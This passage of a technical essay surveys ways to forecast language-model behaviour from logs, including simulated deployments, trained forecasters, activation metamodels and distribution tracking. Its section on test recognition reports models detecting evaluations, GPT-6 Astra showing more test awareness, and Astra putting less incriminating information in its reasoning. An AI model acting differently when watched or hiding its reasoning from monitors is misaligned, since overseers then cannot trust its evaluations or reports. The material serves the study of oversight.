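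Tools are a bigger obstacle, because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files and servers that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' replies. In a trial on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a judge based on GPT-5.4 compared a real continuation with a simulated one and picked which was real. At first, it picked the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time. After the team gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

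The simulator was itself GPT-5.4, so a different judge might detect things this one missed. The original session is also less useful when the new model takes different steps from the old one, which is when a forecast is most needed. Still, replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 produced misbehaviour rates close to the real ones.

OpenAI has kept using the method. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it replayed recent GPT-5.4 traffic to estimate rates of disallowed content. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

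Outsiders can replay conversations too. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44, and the replays identified the better of two models 64 per cent of the time. A business with its own log has more suitable inputs, but fewer of them. With 5,000 logged conversations, a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of responses would appear about 50 times, give or take 7. That is enough to notice a doubling, but behaviours as rare as those in the table would hardly appear.

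### Models that recognise a test

Replaying conversations also makes it less likely that the model recognises a test and changes its behaviour, because real users wrote the messages.

Williams and colleagues measured the effect in three ways with GPT-5.2. First, they gave complete conversations to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations, and 98.9 to 100 per cent of conversations from conventional tests as tests. The signs of a test were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

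The other two measures were based on the model's written reasoning. Explicit remarks that it was probably in an alignment test appeared in 0.018 per cent of real conversations and 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of conventional alignment tests. Reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor the response appeared in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and 0.84 to 76 per cent of the conventional tests. On all three measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations.

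Anyone who probes a model to fill the gaps in a log has to trade coverage against realism. Persistent excitation may require messages that no user would send, and those are likely to look like a test. Messages from real conversations are plausible, but they cover only the directions in which real users vary.

The measurements on GPT-5.2 may not carry over to later models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, found higher rates of test awareness in GPT-6 Astra. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes Apollo's conclusion that the low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were therefore not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness among the limits of its own alignment results for Astra. Labelling misbehaviour is also difficult, because several categories depend on reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra less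 likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there.

### Forecasting from one response

Deployment simulation has to run the model for every conversation it examines. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) train a second model, the forecaster, to make predictions from a response the target model has already produced. Their targets are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The forecaster takes the prompt, reasoning and answer as input, and they trained a separate version to predict each of two quantities.

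- *Rerun consistency* is the chance that the model would give the same answer if it ran again on the same prompt.
- *Counterfactual sensitivity* is how far removing one piece of the prompt, such as a sentence of evidence, would reduce the chance of that answer.

The training labels come from running the target model ten times on each prompt and, for the second task, ten more times on each shortened version. If $c$ of $n$ runs give the same answer as a particular run, including that run itself, its consistency label is $(c-1)/(n-1)$. If eight of ten runs answer "true" and two answer "false", each "true" run is labelled 7/9, or 0.78, and each "false" run 1/9, or 0.11. The sensitivity label is the relative fall in the answer's frequency when a sentence is removed. If "true" falls from eight runs in ten to two, the label is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75.

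An ordinary log can't supply such labels, because it seldom contains the same prompt twice, let alone the same prompt with one sentence missing. Producing them takes many runs. The test set for the sensitivity task contains 281 prompts with 16,320 removable pieces, and at that rate the full set of 5,628 prompts would have required more than three million runs. Once trained, the forecaster needs only a single pass over each new response.

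The next table compares it with two general-purpose models that read the same text without special training. The figures are rank correlations between forecasts and labels, where 1 means both give the same order and 0 means no correlation.

| Target model and task | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, rerun consistency | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, counterfactual sensitivity | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
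| Qwen3.5-2B, rerun consistency | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, counterfactual sensitivity | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |

The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the general models' estimated computation. Its advantage is largest for rerun consistency, where removing the reasoning text lowered the correlation for OLMo from 0.568 to 0.316. Levy and colleagues write that removing the reasoning hurts both tasks substantially, but their figure for sensitivity fell only from 0.723 to 0.714. A prompt and an answer may therefore be nearly enough to predict sensitivity, which is encouraging for commercial models, whose providers often hide the raw reasoning.

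Forecasters transfer to new kinds of questions better for sensitivity than for consistency. The three datasets cover factual claims, logical puzzles and mathematical word problems. A forecaster trained on two of them and applied to the third without further training reached correlations of 0.37 to 0.65 for sensitivity, but only 0.005 to 0.24 for consistency. Up to about 600 further training steps on the third dataset raised the correlations to 0.64 to 0.85 for sensitivity and 0.19 to 0.54 for consistency. All these tests used OLMo as the target, so they don't show that a forecaster trained on one model would work for another.

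The method is also not fully black-box, because the forecaster starts as a copy of the target model. With random starting weights, the correlations for OLMo dropped to 0.534 for sensitivity and 0.477 for consistency. Levy and colleagues conclude that starting from the target is necessary, but the comparison does not show whether another trained model would work as well. A forecaster for a closed model would have to start from another model, because the target's weights cannot be copied.

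The forecaster predicts one feature of the distribution of answers to a single prompt. It does not assume linearity, and it does not need an exact record because the randomness of the answers is part of what it predicts. Instead of persistent excitation, it needs training prompts that resemble the ones it will be used on. It still assumes time-invariance, because the labels describe the model as it was when the team queried it.

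### A linear and a nonlinear forecaster on the same data

*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) measures how much a nonlinear forecaster improves on a linear one. Its method is not black-box, because it uses activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes text. The forecasters take Qwen3.5-9B's activations as it reads a prompt and predict its average activation over the answer, a list of 4,096 numbers, before the model has produced any of the answer. The training data were up to 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with four sampled answers to each prompt.

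The linear forecaster was the most accurate when there were few training prompts. As the number grew, a neural network overtook it, and the linear forecaster levelled off much earlier. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation between prompts that the forecast explains, after training on all 500,000 prompts. WeirdChat collects prompts that provoke unexpected behaviour, and IFEval consists of precise instructions. Neither was in the training data.

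| Test prompts | Linear, last token of the prompt | Neural network, last token | Neural network, whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 0.784 | 0.842 | 0.881 |
| WeirdChat | 0.610 | 0.664 | 0.759 |
| IFEval | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.718 |

The first two columns use the same input, so the difference between them, about 0.04 to 0.06, is the gain from nonlinearity alone. On unfamiliar prompts, most of the neural network's advantage comes from using the whole prompt.

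The linear forecast that explains 78 per cent of the variation uses the activation of the last token, which the model's layers have already computed from the whole prompt in highly nonlinear ways. The method resembles an approximate Koopman linear embedding in which the language model supplies the functions. It does not make an answer a linear function of the logged messages, so it does not justify applying the lemma to the log.

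With more data, the linear forecaster stopped improving well short of perfect accuracy, as one would expect if a straight-line rule cannot fit the rest. The neural network kept improving with new prompts. Sampling more answers to the same prompts helped much less. With 100,000 prompts, going from 2 sampled answers per prompt to 16 raised the neural network's $R^2$ from 0.847 to 0.870 and the linear forecaster's from 0.789 to 0.795. An ordinary log contains the more useful kind of data, since it has many different prompts with one answer to each.

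He and Jiralerspong also forecast the whole distribution of the answer's average activation. These forecasts ranked prompts fairly well by how much their answers vary, but overestimated the variance by 30 to 96 per cent. For Gemma 4, a Google model, the ranking was poor.

One of their experiments suggests a way towards a black-box version. They ran the prompts through an older model, Qwen2.5, and used its activations to forecast the answers of the other two. The neural network's $R^2$ was 0.806 for Qwen3.5, compared with 0.856 from that model's own activations, and 0.819 for Gemma 4, compared with 0.846. An analyst could therefore run the prompts in a log through an open model to forecast a closed one's answers. The analyst would still need something observable to forecast in place of the closed model's activations, perhaps a text embedding of the logged response, and how accurate that would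 be is unknown.

Neither forecaster requires an exact record or the formal excitation condition, and only the linear one assumes a linear relationship between activations. Both assume that the model and its sampling settings stay the same and that the training prompts cover the kinds of prompts that will come later. They predict the average or the distribution of a numerical summary of the answer, from which another classifier can estimate the chance of, say, a deceptive reply.

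### Tracking the distribution of responses

A simpler use of repeated answers needs nothing but text. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose sending a model the same prompt many times, sorting the answers into outcomes, and comparing the frequencies between conditions or dates. One of their measures is the total variation distance,

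$$D(\hat p,\hat q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|\hat p_i-\hat q_i|,$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. When they asked a small Gemini model 50 times for the best music album ever, it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90 per cent of its answers and *Abbey Road* in the rest. When the prompt described the user as American, the shares were 36 and 64 per cent. The distance is ½(0.54 + 0.54) = 0.54.

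How the responses are sorted can determine the result. In their other task, the model had to classify a borrower using rules in the prompt, and the correct answer was "Medium risk". When asked to give a classification followed by an explanation, it sometimes began with "High risk" and corrected itself a few lines later. Those responses count as errors if only the first line is scored, but the final classification was correct in all 100 responses.

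For a system in use, Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest keeping a reference distribution $\hat p_{0,j}$ for each condition $j$ and tracking

$$D_{t,j}=D(\hat p_{t,j},\hat p_{0,j})$$

over time, or comparing each period with the one before. If the analyst sends the same prompts each time, a large distance points to a model change, as in the monitoring of log-probabilities, but this version also describes how the answers changed. The analyst can instead fill in the distributions from production logs by grouping similar conversations. All conversations in a group then count as equivalent, so an input shift within a group can raise the distance although the model is the same. Garcia-Lorite and Merino tested the framework only on the albums and the borrower, not on production logs.

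Small samples also produce distances by chance. When describing how an album's share has changed, the paper treats a difference of up to three answers in 50 as noise. But if the true share were 90 per cent in both samples, the counts would still differ by more than three about a quarter of the time. A monitor that checks hundreds of conditions every week would need larger samples or a higher threshold.

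The framework does not need the lemma's conditions on linearity, controllability or excitation, because it does not generalize from one prompt to another. It does assume that repeated calls are independent and that the sorting is sound. It estimates the distribution of responses under each condition but does not forecast later distributions. The simplest forecast is that next month's distribution will equal this month's, which is the no-change forecast that deployment simulation struggled to beat. With grouped logs, this forecast requires both that the system is time-invariant and that the mix of messages within each group stays the same.
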